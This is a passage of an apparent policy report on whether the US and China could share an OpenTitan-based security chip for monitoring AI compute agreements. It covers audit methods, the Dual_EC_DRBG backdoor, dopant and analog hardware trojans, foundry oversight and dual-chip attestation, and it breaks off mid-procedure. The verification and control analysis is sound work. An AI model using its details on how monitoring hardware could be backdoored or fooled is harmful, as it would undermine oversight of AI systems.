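XiangShan could not simply replace Ibex. Its cores in SpacemiT's chip run at up to 2.1 gigahertz, about 20 times Earl Grey's clock speed. Designers get that kind of performance by having the processor work on many instructions at once and predict which ones it will need next. This adds circuitry for an auditor to read, and the prediction can reveal secrets through the timing of later operations. A root of trust spends most of its time checking signatures and guarding keys, so it gains little from the extra speed.

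The defences are also different. lowRISC lists hardening against side-channel analysis and fault injection among OpenTitan's features. In side-channel analysis, an attacker works out a key from small changes in the chip's power use or timing. Fault injection includes the voltage disturbance described earlier. lowRISC also says that its engineers designed OpenTitan for formal security certification, and that OpenTitan is now also in production for Google's data centres. A high score on a speed test is not evidence that a chip has these defences, was designed for certification or is in production.

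Chinese car chips come somewhat closer to OpenTitan. A new XuanTie core, the E908A, supports ASIL-D, the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard. Chips at that level must detect their own faults, often by running two copies of a core in step. OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip also uses this method, so engineers who have built such a car chip would recognise part of its design. But faults in a car mostly come from heat, radiation or wear, whereas an attacker chooses when and where to cause a fault and may disturb both copies at once.

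No Chinese product based on OpenTitan or Ibex has surfaced. The nearest thing is Elecfans' *RISC V 开源芯片项目*, a Chinese-language guide to OpenTitan with the Earl Grey datasheet attached, which shows some interest among engineers. The lack of a known product is weak evidence that nobody in China uses the design, because makers of security chips tend to disclose little and OpenTitan's licence allows a company to keep its changes secret. Chinese groups may also have built trusted execution environments for RISC-V, which isolate part of a large processor for sensitive programs. These would not replace a root of trust, because they normally rely on one to start safely.

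China has the processor skills to follow Fraunhofer's example, but it would be starting a new project rather than adapting XiangShan.

### Would Chinese instructions split the standard?

RISC-V has a small base set of instructions, to which designers can add optional groups called extensions. An Alibaba scientist counts 125 extensions and more than 1,000 instructions. Companies can also create their own extensions. If Chinese and American chips came to use different instructions, software written for one might not run on the other, and a shared design could split into two incompatible versions.

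On 20 January 2026, China's standards committee for integrated circuits invited proposals that seem to favour both alignment with international RISC-V standards and independence from them. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, the committee wants to translate the international base set, existing extensions and the rules for privileged software into Chinese standards. It also wants independent Chinese extensions, such as for high-performance computing and for the matrix and tensor arithmetic that dominates AI workloads.

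A small security core should be largely unaffected. Ibex uses the 32-bit base set and a few long-settled extensions, such as the one for multiplication. Extensions add instructions and leave the old ones as they were, so a Chinese core with extra matrix instructions could still run a program compiled for the base set. Hashing a file or checking a signature involves no matrix arithmetic, and Earl Grey has separate circuits for cryptography anyway. (Chinese cryptographic algorithms could go into the same kind of circuit without any new processor instructions.)

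A program that used a Chinese extension, however, would stop with an error on a chip without it, or do something unintended if that chip used the same encoding for another instruction. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on an exact list of permitted instructions and the version of the specification, and compiling all firmware to use only those instructions.

They would also have a security reason to ban extra instructions. A manufacturer could add an undocumented instruction that switches off memory protection. Approved firmware would never use it, so ordinary tests would pass, but an attacker who could run a few lines of code could use it to take over the chip. This is a practical concern because the Chinese call also encourages proprietary instructions for particular products, including Internet-of-Things devices, which often have small cores much like Ibex. For a shared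 chip, an auditor should treat any instruction outside the agreed list as a defect, even if it looks harmless.

Divergence is more likely in the larger processor that a network tap or a flexHEG would need beside the root of trust. That processor might have to handle large volumes of data or repeat some of an AI chip's arithmetic, and matrix instructions would help with the arithmetic. In 证券时报's *卡位人工智能机遇强化全链条攻关 电子信息制造业发展"十五五"规划发布*, the analyst Gu Zhengshu presents the freedom to add custom matrix and vector instructions for AI as one of RISC-V's attractions. If the two countries used incompatible custom instructions, they would need two versions of the larger processor's software and a second audit.

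Chinese developers have their own reasons to avoid a split. Cao Changfeng, chairman of the car-chip company Zijing Semiconductor, told 聯合新聞網's *推進Risc-V應用落地 晶心科與陸紫荊半導體簽訂戰略合作協議* that fragmented standards are one of four obstacles to RISC-V in cars. The international remedy for fragmentation is the profile, a fixed list of extensions that software can rely on. Both openRuyi and SpacemiT's V100 support RVA23, the current profile for powerful processors. So even China's most ambitious RISC-V projects follow the common standard, with any Chinese additions on top.

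### Autonomy and cooperation

One reason Chinese officials and companies give for backing RISC-V is that no foreign company can cut them off from it. Liu Bin, of an institute under MIIT, told 周 and colleagues that the 2026–2030 plan as a whole aims to remove choke points and build an industrial base that China controls. Cao says the point of RISC-V for China is that it makes independent control possible. 鉅亨網's *中國AI晶片自主研發面臨新挑戰！美國擬封殺RISC-V、開源晶片架構恐納出口管制* reports that one Chinese maker of graphics processors has already moved its new generation almost entirely to RISC-V in case it loses access to Arm's licences. Pan and Goh, writing for a foreign news agency, describe the planned guidance as part of a drive to reduce dependence on Western-owned technology.

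The other reason is cooperation. Ding Chibiao, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, promised in March 2026 to open more resources to the world and work with international partners. Some foreign companies support this account. *AS dan Tiongkok Perkuat Kolaborasi RISC-V di Tengah Rivalitas Teknologi Cip Canggih* (2026), an Indonesian article based on South China Morning Post reporting, quotes the technology chief of the American chip designer MIPS as saying it works "very closely with China" on RISC-V standards. MIPS has Chinese customers, so it has a commercial reason to speak well of the relationship. The standards work goes through RISC-V International, the Swiss-based body that maintains the standard, where American and Chinese engineers already have to settle technical details with each other.

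The two motives overlap more than they conflict. China can rely on RISC-V only while the standard stays open, and taking part gives it influence over how the standard develops. Shi called RISC-V a valuable opportunity to increase China's voice in the semiconductor industry. Xataka's Spanish article *China quiere usar RISC-V para escapar de Arm/x86* argues that steering an open standard matters as much as manufacturing the chips. China is also hedging. Shenzhen's research programme for 2026, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划*, supports processors with Chinese-owned instruction sets in addition to its funding for RISC-V.

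XiangShan's published source code and Alibaba's compiler changes are real contributions that foreigners can use, and they are better evidence of China's motives than speeches are. But it is much easier for two rivals to write a standard together or share a fast processor than to build a chip that guards keys for both of them, and nothing in the Chinese programme shows that China is willing to do that. It would be safer to design a shared root of trust that would suit China even if autonomy were its only motive. China would then need the right to make the chip itself, keep a complete copy of the source code and tools, and continue using the chip if American engineers left the project.

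## Auditing the design for flaws and hidden backdoors

If the American and Chinese governments each appointed a team to examine OpenTitan's source code and decide whether its country can rely on the chip, both teams would look for honest mistakes and deliberate backdoors. The two can be indistinguishable, because a designer who wanted to leak a key would try to make the leak look like a mistake. Auditors therefore have to take every flaw seriously, whatever its origin.

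Auditors could read the code, simulate it, prove properties of it, trace where secret data can flow, and attack real chips. Engineers have tried all of these methods on OpenTitan or parts of it, so there is some evidence of what each one finds.

### Hunting for planted bugs

One way to test an audit is to hide bugs in a design and see who finds them. Hack@DAC, a contest that began in 2018 at a chip-design conference, does this with open designs. The teams get the full source code, as government auditors would. According to *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), 54 teams took part in the first contest, which used two RISC-V designs. They could use any method, but all relied on simulation and reading the code, because formal proof takes more expertise and they were short of time.

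More recent contests have used OpenTitan. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe how they searched altered versions of it for flaws at Hack@DAC in 2024 and 2025 and at a sister contest, Hack@CHES, in 2025. For each of their methods, the table gives one flaw it exposed.

| Method | How it works | A flaw it exposed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
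| Simulation | Runs the design on test inputs and compares the results with what engineers expect | Debugging functions stayed on in a production chip | Behaviour that no test triggers |
| Formal property checking | Searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks a stated rule | Software could read the secret key of a hashing block | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Information-flow checking | Asks whether a marked secret can reach a forbidden place | Parts of an AES encryption key reached a register that software can read | Secrets that nobody marked |
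| Lint | Scans the code for suspicious patterns | The power manager skipped a check on the boot ROM | Errors that look like normal code |
| Fuzzing | Generates random inputs and steers them towards untested parts of the design | The entropy source could not signal that its health test had failed | Rare combinations of inputs |
| Language model | Reads a piece of code and suggests possible weaknesses | A fixed setting disabled the AES block's protection against power analysis | Faults spread across many blocks |

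Several of these flaws would be useful to a hostile state. For example, a chip that cannot report a failed health test might keep generating keys from a broken noise source.

In another planted bug, a counter added to a hashing block kept it from reporting certain errors until the count passed a threshold. Paria and colleagues caught this in simulation, but a saboteur could choose a much higher threshold. At Earl Grey's clock speed, a 48-bit counter takes about 33 days to run through all its values. A simulator running a thousand times slower than the chip would need about 89 years. Formal tools can avoid the wait because they can analyze the design with the counter already at any value.

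Paria and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough. They also found that a failed test counts as a security flaw only once someone has specified what the chip must protect and from whom. The two governments would benefit from writing that specification together, since each would think of threats the other had overlooked. Many weaknesses involve several blocks, or both hardware and firmware, so auditors who divided up the chip without comparing findings would miss some.

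The contests don't show how much a government audit would miss, because Paria and colleagues don't report what share of the planted bugs they found. The organisers also modelled the bugs on publicly known types of weakness, whereas an intelligence agency would try to invent a new type.

### Proving the processor correct

Simulation tests a design only on chosen inputs, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues attempted such a proof for CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's version of the Ibex core with added memory protection (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, 2025). They then did the same for plain Ibex.

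Ploix and colleagues compared each processor with a machine-readable description of its instruction set. They set out to prove that the processor and the description, starting from the same state, always produce the same sequence of memory reads and writes. RISC-V International adopted the description of the standard instructions as its official reference model in 2020, so neither government would have to accept a specification written by the other.

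Most of their proofs use a form of induction. The software confirms that a statement holds for the first *k* clock cycles after the processor starts. It then shows that whenever the statement holds for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one. Together these steps prove the statement for every cycle. The second step often fails at first because the software also checks states the processor can never enter. Engineers then have to find and prove extra statements that exclude those states, which Ploix and colleagues did by hand.

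Ploix and colleagues found around 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex, nearly all in the parts that Microsoft had added. Two bugs affected plain Ibex, and one of these was more or less harmless. In the other, if software used one particular kind of instruction to change the rules about which memory a program may use, the processor checked the next instruction against the old rules. The researchers don't consider this a significant vulnerability, but extensive testing of the production-ready core had missed it. An auditor would want to know whether the bug is also in Earl Grey, whose source code the engineers froze in June 2023.

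The proof has gaps that matter for a root of trust. It leaves out debug mode, which a saboteur might well target, and the multiplication and division instructions. It also covers only one configuration of Ibex, which excludes the optional bit-manipulation instructions, and another group has found a bug in those. Auditors would have to redo the proof for the configuration used in Earl Grey.

A proof of this kind also does not detect secrets that leak through timing. A separate project, VeriCHERI, found that an attacker could in principle use timing to learn a little about any word in CHERIoT-Ibex's memory. The processor's results were still correct, so comparing it with the instruction set could not have revealed the leak.

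The rest of the chip would be harder to specify. RISC-V International publishes no reference model for OpenTitan's key manager or alert handler, so the auditors would have to write their own and agree that it was right. Another reason to prefer a small core to something like XiangShan is that it is easier to prove correct. Ploix and colleagues could aim for complete proofs because Ibex is small and simple, whereas earlier work on much more complex Arm processors proved correctness only for a limited number of cycles.

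### Attacking the silicon

A chip that matches its specification perfectly can still leak its keys to an attacker with a laser. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests against such attackers. The institute assumed that the attacker had physical possession of the chip and very strong capabilities, which is a reasonable model of a state that hosts a monitoring device in its own data centre.

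The team exposed the silicon with chemical etching and high-precision milling, then recorded the faint light that working circuits give off to locate the parts worth attacking. It then tried to extract keys through side channels and to disturb the chip with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. It tested the Ibex core, the memory, the encryption circuits and the accelerator that does the arithmetic for digital signatures in stages, and checked whether an attacker could use each one to extract a key or divert the program from its intended path.

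Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the evaluation led to "several hardening measures" and better tools, which will benefit future versions of the chip. Neither account lists the flaws, the successful attacks or the effort they took, so it is unclear whether the chips already in Chromebooks have all the fixes.

The laboratory holds a certificate for EAL7, the highest level of the Common Criteria scheme, but the certificate covers the site where the work took place and does not rate the chip. Working with the chip's designers gave Fraunhofer AISEC good access, but the Chinese government would probably want tests by people it had chosen itself.

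The test catalogue for side-channel and fault attacks is open source, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the German measurements on its own samples and add other attacks. If it failed to break the chip, that would be evidence only about the attacks it had tried. These tests are also a poor way to find a backdoor that stays dormant until it receives a secret command.

### What language models can add

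Reading hundreds of thousands of lines of source code is slow, so language models could save auditors a lot of time. Paria and colleagues gave GPT-4o a small part of the design, a description of what that part should protect and a list of relevant types of weakness. When it suggested a bug, they had it write a formal rule that the bug would break, then checked the suggestion with ordinary simulation or proof tools. A language model also wrote tests that reproduced bugs the team had already reported.

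The checking is essential because a rule written by a language model can be valid code and still refer to the wrong signal or the wrong moment. AI agents can also find suspicious behavior without establishing that it is a vulnerability. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a system of AI agents examined part of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator, and flagged one block as possibly forwarding requests without checking whether the sender had permission. In simulation, the block forwarded 30 of 31 test requests to other parts of the accelerator, and the remaining one had an unused address. This is a vulnerability only if an untrusted part of the finished chip can reach that block.

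Neither paper measures how many known bugs a model finds or how many false alarms it raises. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what newer models could do. For now, a model's suggestions are useful leads, but its failure to find anything is weak evidence that a design is safe.

Better models would help attackers too. Anyone cheating on an agreement could search the same public code for flaws and not report them. Baker and colleagues write that openness lets outsiders test a verification system but also helps the prover find ways to fool it. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. But if one government kept any part of a shared chip's design from the other, the original distrust would return.

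### Flaws found by outsiders

Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Saarbrücken, Germany, discovered the best-known flaw in a Chinese RISC-V processor. It lets an ordinary program running on Alibaba's XuanTie C910 write data of its choice anywhere in the computer's physical memory, which an attacker can use to take over the whole machine. *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024) reports that the researchers told Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, in February 2024 and published the flaw that August. The official vulnerability entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2024-44067* (2024), also covers the related C920.

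Nobody can repair GhostWrite in chips that have already been manufactured. The workaround is to turn off the processor's vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, and Linux has done this by default since version 6.14. Intel and AMD can often fix such errors by updating microcode, the low-level instructions inside their processors, but the affected RISC-V chips cannot be updated this way.

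Researchers found GhostWrite by testing finished chips, so it does not prove that open source code lets foreigners find flaws. In *RISCover*, Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) ran the same short instruction sequences on processors from several makers and investigated whenever one disagreed with the majority. Their later tests covered eight processor models. Alibaba had published source code for the C910, but Thomas and colleagues report that the silicon differs from it. They also argue that a leading source-level testing tool could not have found the flaws in Alibaba's two open cores, either because the published code does not contain them or because the tool never generates the instructions that trigger them.

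An audit of a shared chip should therefore include this kind of comparison. The comparison requires a second processor that follows the same instruction set, preferably from a different design team, because two copies of one design would produce the same errors and the comparison would miss them.

Chinese researchers also look for flaws in RISC-V processors. In *Scientists find security risk in RISC-V open-source chip architecture*, Zhang reports that in 2024 a team under Hu Wei at Northwestern Polytechnical University, a major defence research institute, confirmed a flaw that lets attackers bypass a processor's protections without administrator rights. Zhang presents it as a flaw in RISC-V itself, but flaws like this are usually specific to a particular processor. The case shows that Chinese defence researchers have the skills for such an audit, but we can't conclude that they found a fault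 in an American design without confirming which processor was affected.

In both cases the flaw became public. A government that found a flaw in a shared monitoring chip might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it, so an agreement would also need rules on disclosure.

### A published weakness that only its designer can use

Some backdoors would survive all these methods. The usual example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the United States government standardised. Aarne and Petrie mention two American standards that people suspect the National Security Agency of weakening, and Dual_EC_DRBG is one of them. Its specification was public, and the possible weakness was in two of its constants.

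The generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point *Q* by a whole number *n* means adding *Q* to itself until there are *n* copies. This is easy to do, but in practice nobody can work backwards from *Q* and *nQ* to find *n*. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round:

- the output is the x-coordinate of *sQ*, with its first 16 bits removed
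- the next secret number is the x-coordinate of *sP*.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P = dQ*. This person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recovers *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*

and the x-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number. (A second output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right.) From then on, this person can predict every number the generator produces.

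An auditor could read the whole specification and formally prove that a circuit followed it exactly, and still not learn whether anybody knew *d*. OpenTitan uses a different generator, but the same question applies to any constant that a designer was free to choose.

The review that Aarne and Petrie propose, in which designers justify every choice, would work well against Dual_EC_DRBG. Auditors would only have to ask where *P* and *Q* came from and reject the points if nobody could explain, without having to prove that anyone knew *d*. The two governments could then create a replacement for *Q* together. Each would pick a random number, publish its hash, and then reveal the number. They would hash the two numbers together and derive the new point from the result, so neither could steer the outcome.

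Joint justification works less well where engineering involves real compromises, because a designer who wants a weak spot can often defend it as cheaper or more reliable. For example, OpenTitan allows a chip to ignore an alarm from a tamper sensor, and a designer could want this for an innocent reason, since false alarms would shut down working machines. The method does not catch accidental bugs. Presumably nobody decided that Ibex should check an instruction against outdated memory rules, so reviewers had no decision to question.

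### Adapting OpenTitan or starting again

Engineers made most of OpenTitan's design choices years ago, and no Chinese institution is on record as taking part. This need not rule the design out, because reviewers can judge whether each choice is defensible now, without establishing what Google's engineers were thinking in 2019, and replace any that are not.

A suspicious state might still insist on the jointly created chip that Aarne and Petrie describe, because both sides could then watch every decision and plan for attackers with a government's resources. It might also insist on a joint chip for political reasons, no matter how good the review of OpenTitan was.

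On technical grounds, the case for a new chip is weak. New code contains new mistakes, as the proof work on Ibex suggests. The long-tested core had two known bugs, and Microsoft's additions had nearly 30. The comparison is a little unfair because the additions were still at an early stage, but a new joint chip would start at that stage too. It would also lose the benefit of the existing contests, proofs and laboratory tests. And a joint project would give each government's engineers a chance to plant a backdoor, so the finished design would need an audit as thorough as OpenTitan's.

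The two sides would probably do better to keep OpenTitan's digital logic, which they can test and partly prove correct, and jointly design the parts that are closed today, such as the noise circuit and tamper sensors.

### From source code to layout

Even flawless source code must be converted into a chip layout. A synthesis tool first turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and their connections, and other software then places the gates and draws the wires. Thomas and colleagues give bugs introduced during synthesis as one reason to test finished chips even when the source is available.

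Engineers routinely check the first step with a formal method called equivalence checking. A digital chip stores its state in registers, each of which holds one bit. The software pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. For each pair, it searches for a combination of inputs and stored bits that would make the two registers load different values. If no such combination exists for any pair, and the outputs also match, the two versions will always behave identically, provided they start in the same state. Dividing the problem at the registers keeps each part small enough to solve.

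The equivalence check proves that the logic is the same, but a chip's security also depends on how its circuits are built. A synthesis tool may treat the duplicate logic that OpenTitan uses to catch faults as redundant and remove it. The chip would behave as before in normal operation, so it would pass the check despite losing this defence. Synthesis can similarly undermine circuits that mix secrets with random numbers to hide the secrets from power measurements. Auditors would have to confirm separately that these protections are still in the netlist.

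The two governments could also each run the conversion and compare the files, as they could with compiled firmware. Software developers call this a reproducible build. Baker and colleagues warn that chip-design programs may give different results each time because they trade repeatability for speed. They also warn about cost, citing Amazon's cloud business for a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design. A root of trust is far smaller than the chips that need that much computing, so a slower, repeatable mode would probably be practical if the software's maker provided one.

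Identical files would not rule out a backdoor, because the software could have inserted the same one on both sides' computers. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert backdoors into ordinary programs and new copies of itself, with nothing suspicious in any source code. China has more reason to worry about this, because much of the leading chip-design software is American. For example, Paria and colleagues used tools from Synopsys, and Ploix and colleagues used one from Cadence.

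Equivalence checking removes the need to trust the software that produced a netlist, as long as the checker comes from somebody else. A Chinese team could use a checker written in China to compare a netlist produced by American software with the RTL. If the software had added a backdoor that changed the logic, it would show up as a difference. The American team could do the same with its own checker. Writing a good checker is hard, but much easier than writing a full set of design software.

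Auditors need to check that the layout matches the netlist. Standard tools can do this by working out the circuit from the drawn shapes, but they can verify little about a hard macro if the foundry keeps its contents secret. Auditors would also have to look for analogue additions, such as a tiny capacitor that slowly charges and then triggers a backdoor, because a gate-level description would not include them. Once both teams accepted the layout, each could record its hash, giving inspectors an agreed reference for judging the chips that came back from the factory.

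## Making the chip: one factory, two factories, or a chip from each side

After both governments accept a layout, the factory could still make a chip that differs from it. Dominic Rizzo, the OpenTitan founder, told The Stack that he wants to "decouple the security of your devices from the point of manufacture", but an open design can't achieve this alone.

The factory is an efficient place for a state to cheat, because breaking into finished chips takes work on each one, while a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging affects a whole production run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) therefore ranks this kind of sabotage as the more serious threat from states. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues that past betrayals by suppliers make it likely that undetected malicious hardware is in use today. There is no well-documented public case of a foundry secretly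 altering a customer's layout, but a state that had managed this would keep it secret.

### From the approved file to a packaged chip

The details vary between foundries, but the work usually goes like this:

1. The foundry fills in the layout. Designers often receive memories and analogue blocks only as outlines, because the foundry keeps the contents confidential, so the foundry inserts the real shapes at this point. It also adds patches of unused metal that help keep each layer flat.
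2. Software adjusts the shapes. Light blurs very fine patterns, so the software distorts them in advance to make the printed result come out right. A mask shop then turns the data into masks, glass plates that each carry the pattern for one manufacturing step.
3. The factory builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, which holds thousands of small chips. It shines light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, then uses the resulting pattern to etch material away, deposit new material or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. It repeats this dozens of times over weeks or months.
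4. Machines touch each chip with fine needles to test it, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips.
5. A packaging company, often a separate business, connects each chip to metal contacts, seals it in plastic and tests it again.

The first two steps change the layout file for legitimate reasons, so the data used to make the masks would never match the hash of the approved layout. Inspectors would need the complete layout, including the contents of the foundry's blocks, and software to predict what the adjusted masks will print. Even then, a dishonest factory could keep a second version of one mask and use it on a few wafers, or change the implantation settings without changing any mask. The packaging company could swap the chip for another or hide a second one beside it.

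### How small an alteration can be

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed only the implanted atoms, or dopants. A transistor normally switches on and off with the voltage on its input. The wrong type of dopant in certain places keeps it permanently on or off, so its logic gate always gives the same output. The wires and shapes above it are unchanged, so an inspector who photographed only those layers would find nothing wrong.

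The researchers applied this idea to Intel's published design for a random-number generator, but did not alter a real Intel processor. They fixed most of the bits in the generator's internal state, which cut the number of possibilities an attacker would have to try from 2<sup>128</sup> to 2<sup>32</sup>, or about four billion, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. The output still passed standard statistical tests, and the researchers chose the fixed bits so that the generator also passed Intel's built-in self-test. Earl Grey also uses a digital generator to stretch physical noise into a longer supply of random numbers, so a similar change might make its keys guessable.

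Yang, Hicks and colleagues built a real chip with a backdoor for *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016). They added a tiny capacitor to an open-source processor made on a 65-nanometre process. Each time a nearby wire switches, the capacitor collects a little charge, which soon drains away. Ordinary programs switch that wire too rarely for the charge to build up. An attacker's program switches it repeatedly until the voltage is high enough to flip one stored bit, which gives the program full control of the processor. The trigger is about the size of a single logic gate, and chip layouts usually have enough empty space to fit it.

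Neither change appears in the source code or the netlist, so even a perfect audit of both would miss them. Both changes take skill, because the attacker has to understand the layout well enough to pick the right gate or wire. Publishing the design makes that easier. The A2 attacker also has to send the chip unusual inputs after it is in service. A root of trust that runs only signed firmware and answers a few simple commands gives the attacker fewer ways to do this, although a prover could send those commands millions of times.

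The two governments could watch one factory together, have each country make its own chips, or put a chip from each side into every device.

### One factory under joint watch

Aarne and Petrie describe how joint oversight might work for the guarantee processor in a flexHEG. Where possible, the factory's machines would make only the approved design, and an international body would have to authorise any change. Cameras and a representative of each major bloc would be on site at all times, and background checks would look for factory workers with links to intelligence agencies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly suggests on-site inspections to confirm that factories make only authorised chips.

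After manufacture, someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Each production line's output would go to randomly chosen test facilities, and each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a friendly tester or a particular data centre. Sealed packaging would protect the chips in transit. Aarne and Petrie want the whole procedure to be public, since the most likely attackers are member states that would know it anyway. They also propose paying intelligence agencies to try to defeat it.

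They also suggest examining about one device in 1,000 in much more detail. If the foundry has altered *n* devices and inspectors sample a fraction *p* of them, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

For 1,000 altered devices and a sampling rate of one in 1,000, this comes to 63%. A monitoring agreement might need only 10,000 chips in total, though, and the same rate would select about ten. Ten would be enough if the factory had changed a mask for the whole run, because every sampled chip would carry the change. If it had altered just 100 chips meant for one data centre, the inspectors would have less than a 10% chance of picking one. They would need to examine about 300 of the 10,000 to raise the chance to 95%, and they would still have to recognise an altered chip when they examined it.

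A root of trust could also be much easier to oversee than an AI chip, because it is so small. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes a layout for a chip of 7.28 square millimetres that contains OpenTitan and some other circuits. Around 9,000 chips of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, so 50,000 of them would need about six wafers. Inspectors from both countries could stay with those wafers from the first mask to the final seal instead of watching an entire factory for years. The foundry would probably object, since the inspectors would see machines and settings that it keeps secret, but the secrets of an older process are worth less than those behind the latest AI chips.

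Aarne and Petrie think an attacker would have to defeat so many separate checks that even an imperfect version would leave production harder to attack than the finished devices. That seems plausible for a run of a few wafers, but less certain for altered dopants, because a guard watching a machine cannot see which atoms it implants. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique is enough and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where an attack would do most damage. A monitoring chip would surely qualify. The paper also proposes neutral third-party verifiers.

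Joint oversight also has a political weakness. The factory has to be in some country, and that country's government could expel the inspectors or stop the shipments. A shared factory therefore only partly satisfies the condition that both sides can manufacture the chip. The two sides could reduce the risk by making a lifetime's supply at the start, which is affordable when six wafers would be enough. But the stockpiled chips would keep any flaw that researchers discovered later.

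### A copy for each side

Google says an advantage of OpenTitan is that users can choose their suppliers, and could use several manufacturers or control production from end to end. lowRISC sells a service that adapts the design to other processes and foundries. So each government could, in principle, have its own factory make the chip from the same RTL, but the two chips would be physically different.

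Each foundry's process design kit describes its own transistors, wiring and library of logic gates. Synthesizing the design with a different library produces a different netlist, and the layout differs even more. The memories are hard macros, which can't move to another factory, and engineers have to redesign the noise source and tamper sensors. An inspector comparing photographs of the Chinese and non-Chinese chips would find very little that matched, even if both factories had built the design faithfully.

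When the 2024 researchers ported OpenTitan to GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process, they emulated Earl Grey's flash memory and cut it from one megabyte to 64 kilobytes. The flash controller still took up about 35% of OpenTitan's area. To save more space, they suggested removing the accelerator that does the arithmetic for digital signatures. That might suit a small commercial product, but it would change how a verification chip signs its reports. The two governments would therefore have to specify which blocks every version must keep.

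Electronic Design's *Open for Business* (2024) reports that OpenTitan's developers filled the last gaps with chip companies' proprietary blocks because building their own would have taken more effort than it was worth. A Chinese factory would have the same reason to use them. If each side used secret blocks from its own suppliers, the two chips would share only the parts that were already public.

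The audit of the RTL, including any formal proofs, would carry over to both factories as long as nobody changed the RTL. For each factory, auditors would have to repeat several other checks:

- the comparison of netlist and RTL, together with a check that synthesis has kept the duplicate circuits and other defences
- the inspection of the layout, including the contents of the memories and other hard macros
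- measurements of the noise source and tamper sensors at different temperatures and voltages
- the laser, electromagnetic and side-channel attacks
- the preparation of reference images against which inspectors can compare finished chips.

The laboratory attacks are the easiest to overlook. Fraunhofer AISEC has already tested Nuvoton's engineering and production chips, but it plans a new evaluation of the German chip based on OpenTitan. According to Fraunhofer EMFT's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant*, only laboratory tests can establish whether open-source hardware withstands physical attacks. If two wires run slightly closer together in one factory's chip, that chip can leak a key even if the other factory's chip does not.

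### Could a Chinese factory make Earl Grey?

OpenTitan's datasheet doesn't give Earl Grey's process node, the nanometre figure foundries use to label each generation of manufacturing. The node is probably 28 nanometres or larger, because the chip needs on-chip flash, which foundries commonly offer at 40 nanometres and above but rarely below 28.

China has factories of this kind. Chinese companies have long produced chips for bank, SIM and identity cards, which also combine on-chip memory with defences against tampering. Hua Hong, a Shanghai foundry, specialises in embedded memory and offers flash at 90 and 55 nanometres. SMIC, China's largest foundry, also offers embedded flash. A Chinese-made Earl Grey therefore looks feasible, although only a test chip could confirm that it would run at 100 MHz and resist attacks as well as Nuvoton's.

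The next generation, Earl Grey 2, may suit China less well. According to its OpenTitan datasheet, resistive memory will replace both the fuses and the flash, so a Chinese foundry would need to be able to make that memory reliably. SMIC produced 40-nanometre samples of resistive memory for the American company Crossbar in 2017, but samples are weak evidence that a factory can make a security chip in volume today. Auditors will also have more to check, because settings meant to be permanent will be stored in memory that can physically be rewritten, and their permanence will depend on the circuits that control that memory.

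An older manufacturing process might let both sides see more of the chip's design. bunniestudios, the blog of hardware engineer Andrew Huang, describes a security chip made on a 22-nanometre process. Its designers could publish only what the foundry's agreements allowed. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists open process design kits from the American company SkyWater at 90 and 130 nanometres, the German research institute IHP at 130, and GlobalFoundries at 180. With one of these kits, both governments could publish a layout down to the transistors.

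But the chip would be much larger at 130 nanometres. Simple scaling takes the layout from 7.28 to roughly 250 square millimetres, so engineers would probably have to remove some features. They would also have to check that an open kit came with suitable memory. None of the foundries on the list is Chinese, so a Chinese factory would have to open its own process to give Beijing the same advantage. Two governments that wanted to inspect everything might still reasonably accept a few tens of thousands of large, slow chips.

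Even if both factories succeeded, the governments would still have to decide whose chip went into which data centre. Separate factories give each country its own supply of chips but no reason to trust the other's. Putting a chip from each country in the same device might give them that reason.

### Two chips and two signatures

Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries that struggle to collaborate could pass all data through two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc. The device might lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. They don't cover the technical details. Comparing outputs is awkward for attestation because two chips with different secret keys cannot produce identical signatures. If the chips shared a key, either maker could copy it and sign for both.

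The verifier can instead require two signatures on the same statement. Suppose a network tap in a Chinese data centre contains one American-made chip and one Chinese-made chip:

1. The American agency sends both chips the same fresh random number.
2. Each chip separately measures the tap's software and prepares a statement in an agreed format. It includes the tap's identity, the software's hash, a summary of the log and the random number.
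3. Each chip signs its statement with its own key.
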